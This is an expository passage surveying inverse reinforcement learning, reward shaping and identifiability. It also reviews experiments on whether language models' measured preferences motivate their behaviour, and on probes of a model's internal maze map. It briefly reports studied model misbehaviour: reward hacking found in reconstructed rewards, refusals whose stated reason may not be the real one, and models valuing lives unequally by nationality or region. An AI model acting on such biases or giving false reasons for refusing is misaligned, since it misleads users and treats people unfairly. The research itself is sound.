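Under the shaped reward, going to the dock is still the robot's best course, even though the reward seems to favour the middle and penalise the dock. From the left-hand cell, going right twice earns 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, as before. From the middle, going right earns −4, while going left and then right twice earns −5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −4.19, so going right is still better by 0.19. Pacing between the two cells, starting from the left, earns nothing, because the 4.5 for entering the middle cancels the discounted penalty for leaving it, 0.9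 × 5.

With the zero reward, every policy ties for best, including always going right.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping of this kind never changes which policies are best, while any other added reward can change them in some environments. They wanted to help engineers who speed up training by adding rewards for progress. If an engineer gave the robot a reward of 4.5 for entering the middle but forgot the penalty for leaving, the robot would pace up and down forever.

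The dock reward and the shaped reward can lead to different behaviour if the robot becomes less patient, so they are not merely the same goal in different notation. If each step counts only 0.8 times as much as the one before, a robot with the dock reward still goes right. With the shaped reward, pacing from the left-hand cell now earns about 1.39 and going to the dock earns 1.3, so the robot paces. With a potential of 30 in the middle, a fall from 0.9 to 0.89 would be enough to make it pace. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this can happen however small the change, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

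### Ng and Russell's method

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to find rewards for training machines to do what an expert does.

We assume that the agent acts perfectly and that its reward depends only on its state. In each state, the action it took must then lead to at least as high a total reward as any action it didn't take. This gives one inequality for each state and untaken action, and the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour are exactly those that satisfy all of these inequalities.

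Let L, M and D be the rewards for entering the left-hand cell, the middle and the dock. Our robot's behaviour requires that

- 0.19D − 0.9M − L is at least 0, so that right is best from the middle
- 0.09D + 0.1M − L is at least 0, so that right is best from the left

If L = 0 and D = 1, M can be anything from −0.9 to about 0.21. The reward for the middle could therefore be mildly positive, or negative and nearly as large as the reward for the dock. L = M = D = 0 also fits the robot's behaviour, as it would fit any behaviour.

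Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy" and proposed choosing the reward that makes the agent's actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin, summed over all states. In Amin and Singh's restatement (*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016), the rule also subtracts a penalty proportional to the size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. We also have to cap the rewards, because otherwise we could widen the margin indefinitely by scaling them all up.

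In the corridor, the margins add up to 0.28D − 0.8M − 2L. If rewards can range from −1 to 1 and the penalty is small, the rule gives D = 1, M = −1 and L = −1. With a penalty of 1 per unit of reward, it gives L = −1 and zero for the rest, which describes a robot that only wants to avoid the left-hand cell. No size of penalty gives a reward for the dock alone in this range, but a small penalty does if rewards can range only from 0 to 1. The inferred reward therefore depends on whether we think the robot can dislike things, and its behaviour in this corridor doesn't settle that.

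### Dropping the assumption of rationality

People make systematic mistakes, so to infer what someone wants, we also have to work out how they plan. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, which is anything that turns a reward into a policy. They point out that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

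At least three descriptions fit our robot:

- It gets 1 for reaching the dock and plans perfectly.
- It gets −1 for reaching the dock and plans perfectly badly, always choosing the action with the lowest total.
- It gets no reward for anything, and its planner is a fixed rule, "go right".

Most of us would choose the first because the second seems perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations, doesn't help to justify this choice. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward.

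Suppose the shortest program for a person's whole policy is 10,000 bits long. We can produce the policy from any planner and reward that fit it, by feeding the reward to the planner. If that instruction takes 50 bits, no fitting pair can be shorter than 9,950 bits. We can also turn the policy into a fitting pair, by adding a planner that ignores its reward and follows the policy. If that takes another 50 bits, the pair is 10,050 bits long, within 100 bits of the shortest possible. The same is true of a planner that looks only one step ahead, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does. That reward is much like Shah's utility function for the twitching robot.

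Adding two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward, turns a sensible pair into its perverse opposite. The two pairs differ so little in length that a change of programming language could reverse which is shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting computing time wouldn't solve the problem.

They also argue that the pair we would consider reasonable for a human is probably much longer than the simplest ones. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable description has to include the size of each such bias. It also has to say which choices are biases, and people disagree about that, for example over Allais's gambles. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the rest doesn't depend on it, because even if the reasonable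 pair were among the simplest, its opposite would be too.

The shortest version of the "fixed rule" for a strong Go player might be "work out how to win, and do it". We could then identify the player's goal by preferring short programs. But "work out how to lose, and do the opposite" is hardly any longer, and it produces the same moves from the opposite goal. Orseau and colleagues' test for telling agents from devices avoids this problem by assuming that an agent usually takes a best action.

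Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions that don't come from observation, about either what people want or what counts as approximately rational. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

### Watching the robot in other places

If we assume the robot is rational, we can learn more by changing its surroundings. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a cell x. It may also get a smaller reward at another cell, y, and pass through y whenever that isn't out of its way. By moving the walls, we can find out how much further x has to be before the agent settles for y.

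If the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, a few environments are enough to infer the agent's rewards. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by pairing states off and letting the agent choose one from each pair. They then use gambles between those two states to measure how much the agent values every other state, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof. For a hundred states, about twenty environments would determine every reward to within a hundredth of the gap between the worst and the best.

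In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh could only add walls to a ten-by-ten grid, in which one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the 1,300 or so variants they tried got at least one cell's value wrong by more than 5. They found it effective to use several mazes, each chosen to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible.

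*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that observing two experts with the same reward can be enough to identify that reward, apart from an added constant, if their environments differ in the right way. Predicting how the experts would act in a new environment requires weaker conditions.

None of this rules out the zero reward, under which every behaviour is optimal, or the perverse robot, which makes the same choices as the sensible one in every maze. Amin and Singh's method excludes our shaped reward only because it assumes that a cell has the same reward however the robot got there. The shaped reward in the table breaks that assumption, since ending up in the left-hand cell earns −5 when the robot comes from the middle but 0 when it hits the wall.

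### What different kinds of data leave open

We can learn about the robot's reward from its mistakes if we know how it makes them. A common assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that the better an action is than the alternatives, the more often an agent chooses it. If our robot chooses this way, it might go right 87% of the time from the middle, where right is better by 0.19, and 71% of the time from the left, where right is better by only 0.09. A robot with the zero reward would go right half the time, so we can rule out the zero reward. But the shaped reward leaves both gaps unchanged, so it would produce the same percentages as the dock reward.

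Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain possible for several kinds of data, however much of it we collect. Some of their results are:

| Data | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfect agent | Every reward with the same best actions, including zero if all actions are best |
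| Choices of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Shaping, and some changes to rewards for where a step happens to lead |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of a run | Only rewards for impossible steps |

For the third kind of data, we might ask someone whether it is better to step from the left-hand cell to the middle and stop there, or to do nothing. With the dock reward, the two options are equally good, while with the shaped reward, the first is better by 4.5. The robot never faces this choice in the corridor, so we need someone who can judge it. The noise in their answers also has to follow a known formula, so that how often they prefer the better option shows how much better it is. Perfect comparisons would show only which option is better.

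The remaining ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. If we just want another robot to behave well in the same corridor, the shaped reward will do. But the ambiguity can matter when the environment changes. A robot can't get from the left-hand cell to the dock in one step, so a reward of −100 for doing so would fit everything we have seen. If somebody polishes the floor and the robot can slide, this reward will make it avoid a shortcut that the original robot would take. Skalse and colleagues proved that if rewards can depend on where a step leads, rewards inferred from behaviour in one environment may be useless for predicting behaviour in another.

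*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a noisy agent's choices depend only on the differences in value between the actions available in each state, so raising all of those values equally does not change its behaviour. Researchers can still agree on a convention for choosing one reward from each set of rewards that fit the same behaviour. For example, the logarithm of how often the agent takes each action always fits, but it only redescribes what the agent does.

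*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also gives a condition under which behaviour identifies a reward that depends only on the current state, apart from an added constant. Our corridor meets this condition, so the robot's percentages are enough to identify its reward to that extent if we know exactly how noisy the robot is and that its reward depends only on which cell it is in. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the limits to continuous states and actions, such as the position of a robot arm.

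*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a noisy policy, and narrows them down using assumptions such as sparsity, which means that most rewards are zero. Among all the shaped versions of the dock reward, the original has the fewest non-zero entries, so a preference for sparsity would select it. That choice would be wrong if the robot really did like the middle.

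### Being wrong about the mistakes

All of this depends on how we assume the agent errs. Skalse and Abate studied what happens when such assumptions are wrong. If we assume that the agent is perfect, any departure from perfection can lead us to a false conclusion about its reward. The Boltzmann assumption is safer. If we only want to know which policies are best, it works as long as the agent takes the best actions more often than any others. But if we want to rank all policies correctly, we can be wrong only about how noisy the agent is.

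One response is to model the errors in more detail. A person showing a robot how to carry a cup might focus on speed and forget to keep the cup upright. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks for more demonstrations in which the person focuses on whatever the first ones left unclear. It then assumes that the person wanted the same thing throughout but made different errors in each set.

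Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, instead train a system on examples of behaviour whose reward is already known, so that it learns how people's actions relate to what they want. The system came close to the highest possible score on an existing test with flawed behaviour. But somebody has to know the rewards in the training examples, and new behaviour has to resemble those examples.

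### Language models and Alice's poker hand

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models to reconstruct what the models learned to pursue. Developers often train these models to produce answers that score well on a reward learned from people's judgements. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and narrows it as evidence comes in. It also flags prompts for which the inferred reward is unreliable. *Learning from Failures* (2025) reduces the number of rewards that fit by focusing on pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or with little confidence.

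When *The Alignment Auditor* used an inferred reward to train a model, toxic output fell about as much as it did with the original reward. That makes the inferred reward useful, but it doesn't establish that the first model was pursuing it, since different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

*IR³* (2026) then examines the inferred reward for features linked to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers intended. It finds these features in the reconstructed reward, a separate network from the language model.

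Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the agent. In their example, two opposite goals lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will.

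If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether the program estimated its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when that estimate was high or low. But we would have to know that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability, and nobody has labelled the variables in a brain or a neural network.

We could also show Bob's cards to Alice, much as researchers have changed language models' beliefs to see how the models respond. If Bob did have four tens, Alice would fold if she wanted money, but still call if she wanted him to win. However, she would also call if she wanted money and played as badly as possible.

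## Language models that choose consistently: do measured preferences motivate them?

We can ask a language model what it prefers, which we couldn't do with the robot in the corridor. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between outcomes such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a horse. Utility functions fitted the choices surprisingly well, especially those of larger models, and the researchers concluded that AI systems already have values of their own. Others have since tested whether models act to bring about the outcomes they say they prefer.

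### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to reply with one letter. They usually asked each question ten times because a model's answers can vary. They also swapped the two options because some models favour one letter.

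To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as varying from one occasion to the next in a bell curve, and assumes that the chooser picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time. The probability of picking x over y is then

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit the answers.

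Suppose every variance is 0.5, so that the square root is 1, and a language model picks a horse over a kayak 69% of the time and lower poverty over the horse 84% of the time. Average utilities of 0 for the kayak, 0.5 for the horse and 1.5 for lower poverty fit these answers, since Φ(0.5) is 0.69 and Φ(1) is 0.84. They also predict that the model will pick lower poverty over the kayak 93% of the time. If it usually picks the kayak over lower poverty, its preferences form a cycle and no utilities fit.

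Researchers check a fit by leaving some pairs out of the calculation, then counting how often the utilities predict which option the model favours in those pairs. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so two numbers per outcome are a far shorter description of the model's choices than a list of every pair, provided that they predict well.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of the triples they sampled. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, the value required by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The choices made by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly.

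To see whether models used these utilities elsewhere, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But the models were still only saying what they would choose, not acting on a choice, and Mazeika and colleagues say their method mainly asks for stated preferences. It can show that a model ranks outcomes consistently, which is a real discovery about its answers, but the term "value systems" suggests something that also guides what the model does.

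### Forced choices, contexts and prices

A model allowed to answer only "A" or "B" can't say that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that some models chose the same letter regardless of the order of the options, and interpreted this as indifference. They averaged over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, and the utilities then predicted choices better. But Thornley's agent, which isn't indifferent between a concert and the seaside but has no settled preference, might also produce an even split.

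*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they preferred both options equally or that it depended. When asked for their stated preferences, they gave one of these answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Forcing models to choose may therefore explain much of the consistency in the rankings, but it can't explain all of it, because a model that picked at random when forced to choose would not be so predictable.

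Rankings may also depend on what the model is doing when we ask. Mazeika and colleagues found little effect when they changed the language, wording or labels of their questions, or put unrelated computer code before them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the order within some categories changed a lot, and the rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5. For example, a rate of ten lives for one would become about 25 for one or four for one.

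One could reply that a model writing a video script is choosing what its user would say on camera, not expressing its own preferences. But then we need a reason to think that the model does express its own preferences when asked a question without a surrounding task. Trhlik and colleagues treat such a question as one more context.

Exchange rates depend on how much better one outcome is than another, so a consistent ranking isn't enough to establish them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested amounts directly by giving six models a description of a person's tastes and asking how many dollars that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

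Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for a morning flight and $500 for an evening flight, and the tickets cost $300 and $350. The evening flight is the better offer by (500 − 350) − (400 − 300) = $50. If we show the model both offers and ask how much the evening fare could rise before the traveller stopped preferring that flight, it should also answer $50.

Ford and colleagues asked both kinds of question, fifteen times each, and looked for the dollar values that best fit all the average answers. They divided the questions for each model into nine groups. They could rule out a perfect fit in all nine groups for five models, and in four groups for the sixth. The best values they found had a typical error of 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds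 of question clearly favoured different offers.

These were estimates of another person's preferences. A model could rank outcomes consistently for itself and still be bad at guessing what a stranger would pay for a hotel room, and people are inconsistent about prices too. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' rankings, but it is a good reason to ask for amounts in more than one way before relying on an exchange rate.

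### Promising a model what it prefers

We expect people to work harder for a result they rank far above another. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this holds for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to measure utilities for four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. They fitted separate utilities for each model and kind of outcome, which gave 28 fits, and held out 5% of the pairs. The utilities predicted the held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889 across the fits. Saving more members of the same group almost always had higher utility.

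Many of these preferences are ones we would hope for. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, describes models that ranked human lives above animal lives and elephants above cockroaches. But the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe, which their developers presumably never intended. If such rankings motivated a model, it might do worse work for some people than for others.

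Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which "the sponsor will fund the following intervention" if the model's text was judged the best. Two versions of the prompt differed only in whether they named an outcome from the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

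Three other language models judged each of the 8,400 pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcomes. They read each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The results below leave out ties.

| Difference between the prompts | How often the first version won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urging to try hard or no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
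| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The high-ranked outcome made no detectable difference. It did not clearly improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, while urging the model to try hard clearly improved it in 25.

The judges rated the models' writing higher on the same kinds of task when the models were urged, so the 51.2% isn't because the models couldn't write better or the judges couldn't recognise better work. Urging also changed the texts in ways that a computer could measure. For example, reports on technical failures grew by about 66 words, compared with fewer than two when the only change was from a low-ranked outcome to a high-ranked one.

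To check whether even the low-ranked outcome had led the models to do their best, Zhou and Ackerman compared the high-ranked outcome with the prompt that urging had easily beaten. The high-ranked outcome won 48.6% of the time, so it left just as much room for improvement as that prompt had. A wider gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't reliably produce more wins, and texts written with a thousand human lives at stake were no better than texts written with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result.

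The test with harmful outcomes shows that a promised outcome can affect the quality of the writing, which means the models were not ignoring that part of the prompt. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the worse writing may be a mild form of refusal. It isn't evidence that the models were weighing outcomes by their own utilities.

### What the null result leaves open

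A small effect is still possible, since the interval reaches 53.6%. But because more than half of the 8,400 pairs were ties, even a true figure of 53.6% would mean that the high-ranked outcome produced the better text in only about three more pairs out of a hundred than it produced the worse one. That difference would hardly matter to someone who wanted an essay, though it might matter to someone asking whether the model has any motive at all.

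The models may also not have believed the promise. A person told that a good translation would save a thousand lives would want to know who was sponsoring it. In decision theory, an outcome gives an agent little incentive to work if the agent thinks the work has almost no chance of bringing it about. We could ask the models whether they expected the funding to happen, but we would have to trust their answers. The results for harmful outcomes don't show whether the models believed the promise, because a model may decline to help a harmful cause even if it thinks the story is fictional.

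People can also have strong preferences without letting them affect their work. A translator may care far more about a children's charity than about a tobacco company and still translate equally well for both, out of professional pride. Developers train models to be helpful to everyone, so a model may likewise have learned to keep its preferences from affecting its work.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that preferences motivate a model in other situations, and their results support this well. They also write that these preferences "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives", but their results support this only for the models and tasks they tested. They couldn't afford to test the most advanced models.

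### Advice, refusals and effort

Other experiments have found that measured preferences do predict some of models' behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, asked five leading models to rank entities to which someone might donate money. The models ranked 72 entities by comparing them in pairs, and ranked half of them again in a single list. The two methods gave almost the same order.

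In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of two entities a user should give to. The order implied by this advice closely matched each model's own ranking (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order). The models also refused more often to give advice when the question involved entities they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

The match between preferences and advice is weaker evidence of motivation than it seems, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are similar questions. A model could answer both from the same associations without trying to get money to anybody. The refusals are more interesting, since the researchers had not asked the models to treat any entity differently. But if some entities were controversial, that could explain both their low ranking and the refusals. Slama and colleagues note that their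 findings are correlational.

Effort was harder to predict. The researchers told the models that correct answers to yes-or-no questions about a passage would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the entity highly, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. The largest improvement was from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks, which involved searching the web or breaking into practice computer systems, the researchers found no effect, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

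Some models refused to answer reading questions. One refused more often for entities it ranked low, and it sometimes said that answering would be cheating. If that were the real reason, it should have refused equally often for every entity. The difficulty with asking a language model Anscombe's question "Why?" is that the reason it gives may not be the real one.

Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations for the weak effect on effort. Training in helpfulness may suppress preferences that would otherwise affect a model's work, or the preferences may only be associations learned from text, which wouldn't affect its work even without that training. If training suppresses them, they could reappear in situations where the training has less influence. One could test this by comparing versions of a model with different amounts of helpfulness training.

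Preferences measured in simple choices may also fail to carry over to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to simple one-off choices with their moves in games against a partner. The models seemed to care more about the partner's winnings and the environment in the one-off choices than in the games. We couldn't have predicted their moves from the utilities measured beforehand.

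### Choosing a task and then doing it

In all these experiments, models don't have to act on the preferences they state. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead offered 20 models a choice between two tasks and required them to carry out the one they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 10 or 20 temperatures to Celsius. Some tasks were tedious, like putting words in alphabetical order, while others were creative, like inventing metaphors. When the amount of writing was the same, models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, so they weren't just avoiding length. This aversion to tedium tended to be stronger in more capable models.

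In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers estimate that if the questions were similar except that the user wouldn't welcome an honest answer to one of them, a model would choose that one only about one time in seven. Nearly every model's favourites were "leisure" questions, which the researchers made by letting models write freely and then working out what questions would lead to such texts.

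A third experiment used tasks from 44 occupations. Models tended to choose scientific and technical work over work in real estate. The researchers stopped each model after 300 tokens (fragments of words) to save money, but did not tell the models about this limit before they chose.

More capable models were also more consistent. When they chose between questions, their preferences were less often circular (a correlation of −0.67). The evidence from occupational tasks is weaker. When the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position, the correlation was only −0.25 and could easily have been due to chance. They argue that these models should be included because choosing by position is also inconsistent.

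Wang and colleagues call these preferences "revealed" and define them as dispositions to choose one thing over another, much as the behavioural interpretation does. The word comes from economics, where experimenters often give people what they choose. Someone who will receive the wine they pick has a reason to pick the one they would rather drink.

That reason depends on your caring which wine you get. Similarly, having to sort 160 words is a burden to a model only if the model minds sorting words, which is what we wanted to find out. The requirement does ensure that the choice leads to an action, which makes the results more useful to anyone who plans to let models choose their own work. But it doesn't give a model the incentive to be honest that it would give a person.

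The choices also have other explanations. A model may choose the shorter list because it is more likely to make a mistake in a long one, or because people in its training data avoid dull jobs. "Leisure" questions lead to the kind of text that models produce most readily, so a model may choose them without enjoying them or wanting a rest. None of these explanations would make the dispositions less stable. Wang and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether models have experiences.

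Their results are consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's, because a model may reliably choose the shorter list when somebody offers it and still make no effort to get that offer.

### Evidence of a motive

Asking a model to compare outcomes can show that it ranks them, and making it carry out the task it chooses can show that it is disposed to choose some tasks over others. To show that a preference motivates the model, we need evidence that it does other things because they lead to the outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this evidence by promising models outcomes that the models had ranked, and Slama and colleagues looked for it by linking correct answers to donations.

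Changing a model's internal activity can at least show what causes its choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a pattern of this activity linked to which tasks a model prefers when it acts as its usual assistant. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for one task and weakened it for another, the probability that the model chose the first task was about 95%, compared with about 5% when they did the opposite. The same pattern also shifted the model's choices when it played each of six characters.

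This is stronger evidence than choices alone, but the researchers mention that the pattern may represent how well something fits the character the model is playing. In open conversation, strengthening the pattern seemed to make an evil character more evil. Even if the pattern represents a preference between tasks, it may affect only the model's answer when somebody asks it to choose.

We could look for a motive by combining two of the experiments. We would tell a model that it will have to sort 160 words after writing an essay, unless the essay is good enough. We can actually carry this out, unlike a sponsor's promise to save lives, and we can let the model experience it a few times first. If the essays improve, we should also tell the model that it won't have to sort the words however badly it writes, which is the test Ward and colleagues used for intention. A model that was writing well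 to avoid the sorting would then have no reason to make the extra effort, but one that just writes better whenever a prompt mentions a penalty might carry on as before.

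## A language model in a grid world: comparing actions with internal representations

We can more easily tell whether a language model is pursuing a goal if we choose the goal and know the quickest way to reach it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, showed OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a map of a small maze and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. They compared its moves with the best available moves, then looked inside the model for information about its position, the goal and its plan.

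The map was a grid of text symbols, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for walls. The model was given the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose to move up, down, left or right. It then got an updated map and chose again. The researchers used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and ran the model ten times on each. Some grids were open and others were mazes with only one route between any two points. The researchers used A*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest routes, and counted a move as correct if it lay on one of them.

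The model's moves were correct 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. They were always correct on open grids, but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes.

### Altered grids and a useless key

A model could do well without heading for the goal, for example if it tended to move up and right and the goal usually lay in that direction. Arghal and colleagues therefore reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes keep the length of the shortest route the same, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance.

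They also added a key, and in some grids a locked door that blocked the way to the goal.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for the door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short paths, key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths, no key | 75.5% | – |

The model always fetched the key when it needed it, so it can take a step that is useful only as a means to its goal. But it sometimes fetched the key when there was no door, and 75% of its wrong moves on those grids were towards the key. It also favoured the path with the key when both paths were equally short. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with its instructions. With about a hundred runs of each kind, the small drop in how often the model reached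 the goal could easily be chance.

### Reading a map from the model's activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, while a non-linear one is usually a small neural network. If a probe predicts the fact correctly in cases it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that fact.

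Arghal and colleagues gave their probe the coordinates of one cell and the model's activations from just before it began to reason. The probe classified the cell as agent, goal, wall or open space. Repeating this for every cell let them draw a map. A non-linear probe classified about 70% of cells correctly. On 11 by 11 grids, it classified 75.7% correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

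The maps were blurred because the probe often labelled cells next to the goal as the goal too. It labelled the true goal cell correctly 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid. Its best estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids. The maps' accuracy fell from about 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards.

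Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using those from after, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases using the activations from before reasoning. Random guessing would succeed in about 0.1%, but that is a weak baseline because a real path often continues in the same direction for several steps. The activations therefore contain some information about the later route before reasoning, and they contain more about the next move afterwards.

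The researchers also used the decoded maps to examine the model's mistakes. For example, if the goal is four cells to the right of the agent on an open grid but the probe places the goal one row too high, moving up is a mistake on the real grid but part of a shortest route on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

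That may be so, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four directions are often right, so many mistaken moves would count as correct even on a map with the goal in a random place. The model's moves also fitted the decoded maps less well overall than the real grids (82.5% against about 87%), which is odd if the maps show what the model believed. The researchers attribute this to choosing a single most likely cell for the goal, which ignores the blur. The fit improved when they allowed several candidate cells, but that also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

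### Whether the model uses the information

A probe is separate from the model it reads, so it may learn to use information that the model doesn't use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) discusses this limitation at length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step reads. In the grid world, the goal's position is in the prompt, so we would expect traces of it in the activations even if the model were only counting walls.

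Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how large the difference can be. They used a truthfulness probe and broke down the activity of the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers changed up to 27% of its true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that changed their count of objects when researchers altered activations from which a probe could recover little about the count.

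To show that a model uses some information, we have to change that information inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, did this with a network trained to find cheese in mazes. They found eleven groups of activations that tracked the cheese's position, and replaced them with the activations from another maze. The network's most likely move at an important junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. By raising one of 32,768 activations, they could often steer the network to a place they chose, past the real cheese. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track it as well.

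It matters that the network went towards the new place, because an agent avoiding cheese would also need to know where the cheese is. A probe could find the location in either kind of agent. If we changed the cheese location represented inside the network from right to left, an agent seeking cheese would turn left and an agent avoiding it would turn right.

Even a change in the right direction may not be enough to show that an edit moved the agent's goal. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) argues that the model's later computation must also use the edited value according to its supposed meaning. An edit that only makes "left" a more likely answer would send the agent left even into a wall, whereas one that moved the goal would make the agent go around the wall and stop at the new location.

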